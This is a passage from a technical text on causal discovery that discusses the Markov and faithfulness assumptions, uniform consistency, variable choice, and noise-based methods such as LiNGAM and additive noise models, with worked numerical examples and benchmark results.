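A joint distribution does not determine a Markov equivalence class by itself. In the gene example, both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness were needed to narrow the 25 possible DAGs down to the chain, the fork and the reversed chain. The Markov condition rules out 16 because they imply independencies that do not hold in the table, and faithfulness rules out the six triangles. Faithfulness alone would leave eight graphs, including the one with no arrows, in which the genes are correlated for no causal reason.

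Both assumptions are claims about how causes produce statistical patterns, so an investigator needs a reason from outside the data to believe them.

### The case for the Markov condition

The Markov condition is a theorem for a large family of systems, those in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and an error term, the errors are independent of each other, and the graph has no loops. The error term stands for everything else that affects the variable. In the sprinkler diamond, the wetness of the pavement depends on rain, the sprinkler and an error, such as whether a neighbour spilled a bucket of water. Once we know about the rain and the sprinkler, wetness can vary only with that error. The season depends only on its own error, which is independent of the pavement's error, so wetness is independent of the season given rain and sprinkler. The same reasoning works for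 any variable, because its non-effects are functions of other variables' errors.

Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, rests part of his defence of the condition on this result. He calls such systems "pseudo-indeterministic" because they look random only when the errors are left out of the description. But the theorem assumes independent errors, which already presupposes that things with no causal connection are statistically independent. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, calls this the weak causal Markov assumption and points out that it entails the full condition in deterministic models.

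Randomised trials use similar reasoning. If a coin decides who takes a drug, taking it and recovering have no common cause. If the drug also had no effect on recovery, the two would have no causal connection, so by the Markov condition they would be independent. An association between them is therefore evidence that the drug affects recovery.

Supporters of the Markov condition have argued from this that anyone who trusts trials already accepts it. But the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, the condition's best-known critic, argues in *Causation* that an ideal trial gives correct results even in typical systems where the condition fails. She seems to be right, because a trial needs only the weak assumption. Its results don't depend on whether a cause screens off its effects from each other, which is the part of the condition Cartwright attacks.

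### Cartwright's factory

In Cartwright's main example, a city sometimes buys a chemical for treating sewage from a firm called Cheap-but-Dirty. On any day the factory runs, its process yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and whenever it does, it also yields a pollutant. The process is genuinely probabilistic, so no hidden detail determines whether it will work on a given day. Given that the factory ran, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8. If the factory screened them off from each other, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

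The firm defends itself with the Markov condition. It argues that a common cause would screen off its effects from each other, so the factory cannot be the source of both substances, and the pollution must come from using the chemical at the sewage plant.

Glymour replies that the story is incoherent. The city has another supplier, Clean/Green. If using the chemical caused the pollution, then on days when the chemical arrived, the pollution would not depend on who had made it. But the story implies that it does, so the Markov condition rules out the firm's defence. This reply does not save the condition, because an investigator who assumed it would still have to connect the chemical to the pollutant with an arrow or a hidden common cause, and neither exists in Cartwright's story.

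Adding a variable for whether the process worked that day would make the two substances independent given that variable, since both would then be certain to appear or certain not to. This helps only if an intermediate step in the process comes before both substances and determines whether they appear. If "the process worked" just means that the two substances appeared, the new variable is another name for the effects.

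The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the Markov condition by connecting it to intervention. Suppose the chemical still varies from day to day when we hold all its direct causes fixed. The remaining variation has no source elsewhere in the system, much as if an experimenter were setting the chemical at random. If the pollutant varies with it, the chemical must affect the pollutant. This argument depends on modularity, the idea that each effect has its own mechanism, which can be changed without changing the others. In the factory, a single process makes both substances, so nobody can change how often it yields one without changing how often it yields the other. On this view, the argument does not support the condition for the factory.

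Hausman also thinks that modularity is common. As Cartwright reports his view, the full cause of anything is so complex that any two effects will have some causes they do not share, and one could use those to manipulate each effect separately. Her counterexample is a carburettor, in which the shape of the chamber influences how air flows through it, how much petrol leaves a tube and how the pressure changes. An engineer therefore cannot alter one of these relations without altering others. This is a good objection to modularity as a general truth about causes, but not yet to the Markov condition, which would still hold for a set of identical carburettors with independent errors. If the chambers differed in shape and nobody recorded the differences, shape would be an ordinary hidden common cause.

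Glymour's broader complaint is that the factory does not exist. He says relativity survives even though one can also imagine a particle accelerating past the speed of light. He challenges critics to build a system without feedback that violates the condition, using hammers and nails, batteries and light bulbs, or household chemicals, and accounting for all the causes. He compares the condition to the claim that rabbits have no opposable thumbs, which is neither a law of physics nor a truth of reason but is so rarely false that trying to catch rabbits by the thumb would be a bad strategy.

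Real data often appear to violate the condition. Cartwright lists quantities that follow the same trend over time without any causal link, and samples that mix different populations. Suppose two traits are independent within each of two equally large populations, but each trait has a frequency of 90 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second. In the mixed sample, half the people have each trait, but 41 per cent have both, rather than the 25 per cent expected if the traits were independent. Glymour attributes such cases to ignorance, here of which population each person belongs to. He may be right about the complete system, but an investigator has to apply the condition to the measured variables.

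Quantum physics provides a real case with the same structure as the factory example. In the earlier two-lamp example, the switches can be set so that the lamps should match. Each lamp is on half the time, so if the way the particles were prepared screened off the two results from each other, the lamps would match half the time. They can match about 85 per cent of the time, and as explained earlier, no further hidden common cause could account for the results at every switch setting. So the Markov condition fails unless there is a perfectly hidden influence between the lamps. Quantum correlations therefore refute the idea that a common cause must screen off its effects from each other, but they give little reason to expect violations in the macroscopic systems that Glymour's challenge concerns, such as gardens or sewage plants.

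### When two paths cancel

Faithfulness can fail in perfectly ordinary systems. Suppose X, Y and Z are standardised, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and that they are related by linear equations with independent normal noise:

- Y = 0.5X + noise
- Z = 0.6Y − 0.3X + noise

X affects Z along two paths. The path through Y contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the direct arrow contributes −0.3, so the correlation between X and Z is exactly zero. The correlation between X and Y is 0.5, and the correlation between Y and Z is 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45.

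The PC algorithm finds that X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, so it reports X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the arrow from Y to Z. An investigator who believed it would expect raising Y by one unit to leave Z unchanged, but doing so would raise Z by 0.6. They would also expect raising Z by one unit to raise Y by 0.45, but doing so would leave Y unchanged.

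Some systems are designed so that effects cancel in this way. A heating controller that measures the outdoor temperature is an example. Cold weather cools a room directly, but it also makes the controller turn up the boiler, which warms the room. If the controller is well adjusted, the room's temperature is independent of the weather. The algorithm would then infer that the boiler does not warm the room, and that the room's temperature affects the boiler. Glymour and Cartwright disagree about whether effects also cancelled in a trial of payments to released prisoners.

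More data would not expose the mistake, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph, X → Y ← Z, and has exactly the independencies that graph implies. *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2024) describes faithfulness as untestable, and in this example it is. Some other violations can be detected. The two fair coins and the bell are independent in pairs but dependent given the third variable, and no DAG implies that pattern. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) cites a count of 18,300 patterns of independence that four variables can have. Only 185 of these match a class of DAGs, so an investigator who finds any of the others knows that faithfulness to a DAG has failed.

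Assumptions weaker than faithfulness do not help with the cancelling paths. One such assumption is that the rule described earlier, looking for the fewest arrows, finds the true class. Teh and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough for algorithms whose output is a DAG that is minimal in any of the usual senses. In the example, the true graph has three arrows and the collider has two, so looking for the fewest arrows gives the same wrong answer. Teh and colleagues conclude that getting beyond faithfulness requires something extra, such as background knowledge.

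### The measure-zero defence

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an enormous coincidence. If the three coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that the direct effect of X on Z was exactly minus the product of the other two would be zero. The combinations that cancel form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible coefficients, and a surface has no volume, so the set of these combinations has measure zero. According to Glymour, he and his colleagues proved this for continuous variables, and Christopher Meek extended the result to variables with finitely many values.

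The heating controller shows one limit of this defence, since an engineer does not choose its settings at random. The defence also requires one to give a missing arrow a positive probability beforehand. Otherwise, if every variable has some slight effect on every later one, an exact independence between X and Z is just as improbable as a cancellation. Glymour accepts this and describes the method in Bayesian terms, as a prior that gives zero probability to coefficients that cancel. He argues that allowing such cancellations would make inquiry hopeless, because one could explain away any result by imagining an unobserved cause that exactly offsets it.

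Robins and colleagues add that many statisticians rely on the faithfulness assumption without naming it. A researcher who drops a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero is treating conditional independence as a sign of no causal effect.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Real samples create a worse problem, because an investigator cannot tell a zero correlation from a small one. Suppose the direct effect of X on Z is −0.25 and the other coefficients stay the same. The distribution is now faithful, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. A standard test at the 5 per cent level needs about 3,100 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation. With 500 cases, the test misses it about four times in five, although that is enough to detect the other dependencies. When it does, the algorithm outputs X → Y ← Z, as it did when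 the cancellation was exact.

With enough cases, it finds the third line and correctly reports a triangle with no arrowheads. The small sample gives two definite arrows, one of them backwards.

| Direct effect of X on Z | Correlation of X and Z | Cases needed for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | about 780 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | about 3,100 |
| −0.29 | 0.01 | about 78,000 |
| −0.299 | 0.001 | about 7.8 million |
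| −0.3 | 0 | no number is enough |

For each row except the last, some sample size is large enough, but no single size is enough for all those rows. The investigator also does not know which row describes the system.

Statisticians express this as the difference between pointwise and uniform consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution that the assumptions allow, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if its worst chance of error over all those distributions goes to zero. Only a uniformly consistent method can guarantee in advance that a particular sample size, such as 10,000 cases, will keep the risk of error below 5 per cent. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) defines both for tests that can also return "no conclusion". A uniformly consistent test controls the risk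 of accepting a false value as long as the true effect differs from that value by at least a fixed amount.

Robins and colleagues proved that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, pointwise consistent tests for causal effects exist but uniformly consistent ones do not. Their proof allows for hidden common causes. In their example, an unmeasured factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8, while smoking raises disease by 0.72. Since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, smoking and disease are uncorrelated despite the large effect. Faithfulness rules out this exact combination but allows others arbitrarily close to it. For every sample size, there are two distributions with different causal effects that cannot be told apart from the data. So no confidence interval for such an effect can be both valid and sure to shrink towards the true value.

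When the order of the variables is unknown, the problem remains even if we assume there are no hidden common causes. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) state in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that no method can estimate Markov equivalence classes with uniform consistency under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions.

Zhang and Spirtes use a linear model with the same shape as part of the garden example, where rain and the sprinkler make the pavement wet and wetness makes it slippery. An investigator can infer the direction of the arrow from wetness to slipperiness only because rain and the sprinkler form a v-structure at wetness. As their effects on wetness weaken, the v-structure becomes harder to detect, and in the limit wetness and slipperiness are just two correlated variables whose arrow could point either way. So even when no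 paths cancel, wetness can have a large effect on slipperiness under one distribution and no effect under another that is almost identical.

### What strong faithfulness excludes

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency with a stronger assumption called λ-strong-faithfulness. Every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero must have an absolute value greater than a fixed number λ. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for others.) The system with a direct effect of −0.25 satisfies the assumption if λ is 0.04 but not if it is 0.06. An investigator who knows λ can calculate how many cases are enough.

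The measure-zero defence no longer applies, because the excluded surfaces now have thickness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much space these surfaces take up. For three variables with every pair adjacent, there are six surfaces, one for each correlation or partial correlation that could be zero. As the number of variables grows, the surfaces quickly become more numerous and more curved, so they fill more of the space.

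Uhler and colleagues simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, almost all systems violated the assumption when λ was 0.1, about 90 per cent did at 0.01, and about 70 per cent did at 0.001. In the table of sample sizes, 78,000 cases are enough to detect most correlations of 0.01. Even a researcher with that many cases should expect at least one important dependence to be weaker than 0.01 in nine out of ten such systems.

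Some violations come from weak arrows and others from paths that nearly cancel. In a tree with all arrows pointing away from one variable, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of coefficient values violating the assumption in such a tree with p variables is still at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), which is 63 per cent for 101 variables and a λ of 0.01. Requiring every coefficient to be at least 0.25 in size makes violations much rarer in trees, but it makes hardly any difference in graphs where two variables are both joined to each of the others, because these contain many paths that can cancel. With ten variables, at least 64 per cent of the coefficient values for such a graph violate the assumption even when λ is 0.001.

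These shares depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed. Uhler and colleagues note that the shares would be higher if small coefficients were more common, and lower if most were close to −1 or 1. A violation also does not necessarily make the whole graph wrong, since missing one weak dependence may affect only a small part of it. But the PC algorithm cannot reliably recover the complete equivalence class without a slightly weaker version of the assumption, and Uhler and colleagues found that this version excludes nearly as large a share.

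There is some evidence that the methods can work anyway. Glymour and his collaborators analysed 45 observations of grass in the Cape Fear estuary and predicted that, of 14 measured variables, only acidity directly influenced how much grass grew. The biologist who had collected the data thought salinity mattered too. The researchers then obtained the biologist's thesis, which reported a greenhouse experiment where salinity made no difference once acidity was held constant. Glymour lists four more successes. He chose the examples himself, so they show that the assumptions can lead to correct answers in real systems, but not how often.

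### Which weak edges matter

Strong faithfulness rules out weak arrows, which is more than some questions require. Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder assumption, that a small correlation between two variables means a small direct effect. It requires every correlation and partial correlation between adjacent variables to be at least k times the coefficient on the arrow between them, in absolute value. When the direct effect of X on Z is −0.25 and their correlation is 0.05, the correlation is a fifth the size of the effect, so the system satisfies the assumption if k is 0.2 but not if k is 0.3. The assumption allows weak arrows, but methods that rely on it must sometimes return "no conclusion". Spirtes and Zhang later developed a version that applies only to triangles.

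Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, works out how allowing weak edges affects the length of an honest confidence interval. An interval is honest if it contains the true effect with at least the stated probability, say 95 per cent, for every graph and distribution that the assumptions allow. Zhao compares the expected length of such an interval with that of the best interval for someone who already knows the graph.

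Suppose W affects X, X and Z have a correlation of 0.5, and Y = 0.2X + 0.6Z + noise, but it is unknown whether X affects Z or Z affects X. If X affects Z, the total effect of X on Y is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If Z affects X, the total effect is 0.2. The correlation between W and Z shows which direction is correct, because W and Z are dependent if X affects Z and independent if Z affects X.

If the edge between X and Z is weak, confusing the graphs hardly changes the answer. With a correlation of 0.01 between X and Z, the two possible effects are 0.206 and 0.2. Zhao calls such an edge benign. A weak edge from W to X is malignant. If its coefficient is 0.02, the correlation between W and Z is either 0.01 or 0, depending on the graph. Those values are very hard to tell apart, but the possible effects are still 0.5 and 0.2, so a valid confidence interval has to cover both.

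Zhao proves that, near a system in which one edge is missing, this distinction determines how much longer the honest interval must be than the ideal one. A weak edge is benign if deleting it leaves the effect identifiable and all the equivalent explanations of the data give the same value for it. The honest interval is then longer by at most a bounded factor, and in about 97 per cent of the benign cases with five variables it need not be longer at all. For a malignant edge, the ratio of the honest interval's length to the ideal one's grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Since the ideal interval shrinks at that same rate, the honest one does not shrink.

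Part of this problem comes from requiring a single interval. An investigator could instead report a separate interval for each candidate graph, for instance "close to 0.2 or close to 0.5". Zhao shows that this set is honest and that its total length does shrink as data accumulate. The results assume linear Gaussian models, a known list of edges that might exist, and a version of the triangle assumption. They do not cover cases with several weak edges at once.

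### The choice of variables

Even if both assumptions hold for one description of a system, they may fail for another. Spirtes considers two particles whose positions, P and Q, are independent and causally unconnected. Each position has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone could describe the same particles with two other variables:

- C = 2P + Q
- D = P + 2Q

Anyone who knows C and D can calculate P and Q, so no information is lost. But C and D have a correlation of 0.8. In Spirtes's account, neither causes the other, since changing C while holding D fixed has no later effect on D. Nor do P and Q count as hidden common causes, because C and D redescribe them at the same moment. So C and D are dependent without any causal connection, and the Markov condition fails.

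A rule against logically related variables would not exclude C and D, because they can take any pair of values. The relation between the two descriptions is also symmetrical, since each pair of variables is a mixture of the other. Spirtes considers whether P and Q are the real variables because each belongs to its own region of space. He points out that this does not help in psychology or economics, where variables such as inflation and national income do not occupy separate places.

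The distribution may not determine which variables to choose. If P and Q are normally distributed, P + Q and P − Q are also independent, as are infinitely many other pairs. Describing a system with different variables can also complicate a simple graph. Spirtes starts with one arrow between two variables, combines them in the same way as P and Q, and gets a graph in which each new variable affects the other.

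Combining variables creates another problem. Researchers once measured total cholesterol, the sum of a kind that causes heart attacks (LDL) and a kind that prevents them (HDL). A drug could lower the total by lowering either one, with opposite effects on the heart, so "the effect of lowering cholesterol" has no definite size. Even a randomised trial shows only what one drug does, not whether lowering the total another way would have a different effect.

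### Inferring order without given variables

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, tries to avoid taking the variables as given. He starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. A factorisation is a set of these variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each always picks out exactly one outcome. The factors serve as independent basic ingredients. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one other factor.

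In Garrabrant's simplest example, the outcomes are the four pairs of bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether they are equal. Suppose the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Probability | X | Y | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | equal |
| 01 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | unequal |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | unequal |
| 11 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | equal |

The bits X and Y are equal 90 per cent of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so X is independent of V, which records whether they are equal. Garrabrant takes this to mean that the histories of X and V share no factors. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or V. None is in V's, so all of them are in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history contains all of V's. V varies, so its history is not empty. Y's history therefore contains all of X's factors and at least one more, which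 means that X comes before Y.

This is consistent with the earlier result that two variables alone never reveal the direction of an arrow, because Garrabrant also treats V as a variable and interprets its independence from X as part of the structure. The same table could arise with Y first, if X differed from Y in 6.9 per cent of cases where Y is 1 and 14.3 per cent of cases where Y is 0. The independence of X and V would then be a coincidence, so the inference needs an assumption much like faithfulness, applied to a larger collection of variables. Garrabrant proves that two variables have separate histories exactly when they are independent in every distribution that the factorisation allows, but an investigator sees only one distribution.

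The approach gives one answer to Spirtes's question about which variables are the right ones. Garrabrant imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. The symbol could also be described by its number and whether it is "bleen" (blue and 0, or green and 1) or "grue" (green and 0, or blue and 1). Number and colour are independent, but number and bleen are not, unless the probabilities happen to balance. When they don't balance, number and colour count as more basic, and bleen as derived from them.

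Someone still has to decide which outcomes to distinguish, so Garrabrant claims only to make fewer assumptions about how to divide up the world. The number of factorisations also grows very fast with the number of outcomes, from four for four outcomes to 1,681 for eight and more than 10^21 for 24. The true structure may include distinctions that the outcomes do not show, so there is no obvious limit to the number of models one would have to check. Garrabrant leaves open whether any algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a given set of independencies.

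## Assumptions about equations and noise

If each variable can depend on its causes in any way, equivalent graphs always fit the data equally well. An investigator who restricts the form of this dependence can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow, even with only two variables and no independencies to test.

Researchers usually write such restrictions as equations of the form Y = f(X, N), where the noise N stands for everything else that affects Y and is independent of X. Any joint distribution of X and Y fits this form. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains, one can always use an independent random number to pick Y with the probabilities P(y | x), and generate X from Y in the same way. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) prove in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* that, for any number of variables, equations with a given graph and independent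 noise can generate any distribution that factorises according to that graph. To favour one direction, an investigator must also restrict f or N.

### How the tie breaks, and how it returns

Let X and N be independent, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and let Y = X + N. In the causal direction, Y − X equals N, so it has the same three equally likely values whatever X is.

For the reverse direction, we can regress X on Y. X has variance 2/3, Y has variance 4/3 and their covariance is 2/3, so the slope is 0.5.

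| Y | Probability | Possible values of X | Residual, X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/9 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2/9 | −1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 0 | 3/9 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |

The residual averages zero in every row, so it is uncorrelated with Y. But it is not independent of Y, because it is always 0 when Y is 2 and varies when Y is 0. The reverse model therefore fails. Fitting a curve instead of a line would not help, because subtracting a function of Y shifts the possible values of X in each row without changing how many there are. There would still be one value when Y is 2 and three when Y is 0.

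Among models in which Y causes X, the table rules out only those where X is a function of Y plus noise independent of Y. Y could still cause X in a model where X is more random when Y is near zero.

Now let X and N be standard normal instead. Y has variance 2, and the slope of X on Y is again 0.5. The residual M is X − 0.5Y, or half of X − N, with variance 0.5. M and Y are uncorrelated, and because they are jointly normal, they are also independent. X = 0.5Y + M is therefore just as good a model as Y = X + N, and the joint distribution again does not determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

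The Darmois–Skitovich theorem explains why the normal distribution is special. Y and M are both weighted sums of the independent variables X and N. The theorem states that two such sums can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is normal.

### Linear equations with non-normal noise

*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2005) applies this idea to any number of variables. If every equation is linear, the graph has no cycles, there are no hidden common causes, and every noise term varies and has a non-normal distribution, then the joint distribution determines the whole DAG. The method is known as LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model".

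Under these assumptions, each measured variable is a weighted sum of the independent noise terms. Independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, recovers the weights but not the order or scale of the noise terms. The absence of cycles then determines which noise term belongs to which variable. A later version of the method regresses all the other variables on each candidate. A candidate that is independent of all the residuals has no causes among the measured variables, so the method removes its contribution and repeats the search on the rest.

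LiNGAM does not require faithfulness, as long as every arrow has a non-zero coefficient. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the noise was normal and the wrong graph, X → Y ← Z, fitted perfectly. If the noise is non-normal, the residual for Y under that graph depends on Z, so the mistake can be detected from the data.

If only some of the noise is normal, the data may determine only some of the arrows. In a linear chain X → Y → Z where only Z's noise is non-normal, the data determine Y → Z but not the direction between X and Y. If the noise is nearly normal, detecting the dependence in the residuals may take a very large sample.

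Measurement error can reverse the causal direction that LiNGAM infers. Suppose the temperature of a metal rod determines its length almost exactly, but the thermometer is unreliable. The thermometer reading is then a linear function of the rod's length plus independent noise. Unless the length and the noise are both normally distributed, LiNGAM would infer that the length affects the temperature.

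### Nonlinear equations with additive noise

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed that curved relationships can also reveal the causal direction, even when the noise is normal. Their model is Y = f(X) + N, where f can be any smooth function and N is independent of X. For example, suppose X is normal and Y = X² plus a little noise. When Y is near 4, X is close to 2 or −2, and when Y is near 0, X is close to 0. X therefore can't be a function of Y plus noise independent of Y, because the noise would have two clusters when Y is near 4 and only one when Y is near 0.

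Peters and colleagues show that a reverse model exists only if f and the distributions of X and N together satisfy a particular differential equation. If X and N are both normal, f must be linear. Under some smoothness conditions, every reversible case belongs to one of five families, one of which is the linear normal case. For a given f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that allow a reverse model occupy at most three dimensions of an infinite-dimensional space. This argument resembles the measure-zero defence of faithfulness and has the same weakness, since identifying the causal direction in a system close to a reversible one takes a great deal of data.

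Peters and colleagues extend the result to larger graphs. Their algorithm finds a variable with no effects by regressing each variable on all the others and testing whether the residual is independent of them. It then removes that variable and repeats the search. Like LiNGAM, it assumes that every arrow makes a difference but does not assume faithfulness.

The assumption about the world is that the cause shifts the effect's distribution without changing its shape or spread. It fails if, say, spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones. It can also fail because the investigator left out a variable in the middle. If M = X + N₁ and Y = M² + N₂, both steps have additive noise. Without M, the equation becomes

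Y = X² + 2X·N₁ + N₁² + N₂,

and the term 2X·N₁ makes the noise larger when X is far from zero. Other researchers have proved similar results for noise whose spread depends on the cause, or for effects that someone has recorded on a distorted scale, but each result needs its own restriction.

These theorems apply to continuous variables. There are related results for discrete ones, but yes-or-no variables often contain too little information to show which is the cause. In the three-gene example, the natural equivalent of additive noise is a random flip between active and inactive that is equally likely whichever value the cause has. This model fits X and Y in both directions, because Y differs from X in 20 per cent of cells whichever value X has, and X differs from Y in 20 per cent whichever value Y has. It fits Y and Z in neither direction, because Z differs from Y in 10 per cent of cells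 with Y active and 30 per cent of the rest, while Y differs from Z in 25 per cent of cells with Z active and 12.5 per cent of the rest.

### Equal noise variances

Restricting the size of the noise can make Markov equivalent DAGs distinguishable, even when the equations are linear and the noise is normal. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, prove that the joint distribution determines the whole DAG if all noise terms have the same variance and there are no hidden common causes.

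In the normal example above, X and N both have variance 1. In the reverse model, Y has variance 2 and M has variance 0.5, so assuming equal variances rules out that model. With more variables, the one with the smallest variance has no causes among the others. One can then remove its contribution and apply the same reasoning to the rest.

However, variances depend on units. Suppose someone records X in units half as large, which doubles every value. The true model becomes Y = 0.5X + N, with noise variances of 4 and 1. The reverse model becomes X = Y + noise, with noise variances of 2 and 2. The equal-variance assumption now leads to the wrong arrow, although only the units have changed.

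Peters and colleagues say this makes the theorem unsuitable for many applications, and Peña (2018), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances*, advises judging the assumption separately in each domain. It might be reasonable for identical instruments at similar sites, but using the same units is not enough. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target. Both are distances, but the effect may vary less than the cause.

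Counts avoid the problem of units. If a count follows a Poisson distribution given its causes, its variance given those causes equals its mean. If a road averages two accidents on ordinary days and six on icy days, and both kinds of day are equally common, the mean over all days is 4 but the variance is 8. The excess shows that the calculation is missing a cause, and a method can use this to put the variables in causal order. But a hidden common cause, or counts that don't follow a Poisson distribution, could also produce an excess.

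### How simulations reveal the causal order

Researchers often test discovery methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues found that in the usual simulations, the variances of the variables reveal much of that graph. A typical simulation draws each coefficient at random between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. About two thirds of the coefficients are therefore larger than 1 in absolute value, and each of those makes the effect vary more than the cause. The effect's own noise adds more variance, so variance accumulates along the arrows.

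"Beware of the Simulated DAG!" (Reisach et al., 2021) defines "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with a lower variance to one with a higher variance. It is 0.5 if variance gives no information about the causal order, but it averaged more than 0.94 in the paper's linear simulations. A simple procedure that sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each on the earlier ones, did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for a graph by continuous optimisation.

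When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to have variance 1, the versions of these methods that assume equal noise variances did far worse. None of the continuous methods they tested recovered the true DAG or even its equivalence class. In a well-known real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57.

Even rescaled data can contain a clue to causal direction. In a chain where every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling does not change correlations, so one can still guess that the arrows point towards the stronger correlations. Reisach and colleagues show that a rule of this kind does better than chance at telling a simulated chain from its reversal, though the two are Markov equivalent. The rule's success depends on how the simulation draws its coefficients,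 and coefficients in real systems may be distributed differently.

### Accuracy on real pairs

The most common test on real data is the Tübingen benchmark, a collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as the altitude and temperature of cities or the age and height of people. The task is to say which variable is the cause, so guessing is right half the time.

Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan warn in *FoundCause* (2026) that linearity, additive noise and equal variances may each fail in real systems. In *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026), LiNGAM did no better than guessing. It was right on 44 of 100 pairs, while a newer method was right on 62. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tested two versions of a method based on nonlinear additive noise on 98 pairs, which scored 54.1 and 66.3 per cent.

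Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different pairs and rules. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) evaluated several methods on nearly the same pairs, without tuning, and required an answer for every pair. Weighted scores ranged from 54.5 to 77.2 per cent. The highest came from SLOPE, which looks for the direction that allows the shorter description of the data. SLOPE's published score was 82.4 per cent, but Stienstra could roughly reproduce that figure only by leaving out the pairs on which SLOPE had given no answer.

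Stienstra sorted the cases by one variable, compressed the changes in the other with an ordinary file compressor, and compared the two directions. This method scored 76.0 per cent on the same 100 pairs, and its difference from SLOPE was well within chance variation. The result suggests that real pairs contain some information about causal direction, but it gives little support to any particular equation.

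Even the best of these scores means that roughly one arrow in four is wrong, on a task where the investigator already knows that one of the two variables causes the other. The reference answers are also uncertain, because they come from expert judgement rather than experiments and because, as *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* notes, some pairs may have hidden common causes.

### Data from several environments

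An investigator can avoid assumptions about the shape of the equations by comparing several environments, such as hospitals, countries or tissues. Suppose the three genes form the chain X → Y → Z, with the same probabilities as before. In a second tissue, X is active in 20 per cent of cells instead of 50, but Y responds to X and Z responds to Y exactly as in the first tissue.

Y is now active in 32 per cent of cells instead of 50. Among cells with Y active, the share with X active falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Each graph needs a different number of changes to explain this:

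| Graph | Factors that differ between the tissues |
|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | P(x) |
| X ← Y → Z | P(y) and P(x given y) |
| X ← Y ← Z | P(z), P(y given z) and P(x given y) |

All three graphs can still reproduce both tables. The chain is preferable only if differences between environments tend to affect few mechanisms. Squires and Uhler likewise describe an intervention as changing some factors and not others, so on this assumption the second tissue resembles an unplanned experiment.

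Invariant causal prediction uses a more specific assumption to find the direct causes of one chosen variable. It tests every set of possible predictors and keeps the sets that predict the variable in the same way in every environment. For gene Y, the empty set fails because Y's overall frequency changes between the tissues, and {Z} fails too. {X} and {X, Z} pass because Y has the same probabilities in both tissues given X, or given both X and Z. The method reports only the variables in every passing set, which here is X.

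If the tests are valid at the 5 per cent level, the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting any variable that is not a direct cause. This limit holds only if no environment acts directly on Y's mechanism. If the second tissue also suppressed Y, {X} would fail the test. If the environments hardly differ, the empty set will pass and the method will report nothing.

Sometimes the noise stays the same across environments while the effect changes. Take the two normal variables again, with X and N both of variance 1, and suppose that Y = X + N in one environment and Y = 2X + N in another. Within either environment, the two directions fit equally well. But the noise in the reverse model, where Y causes X, has variance 0.5 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. X must therefore be the cause if we assume that noise variances can't change between environments. Without that assumption,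 the data still don't determine the direction.

### When the cause and the mechanism vary independently

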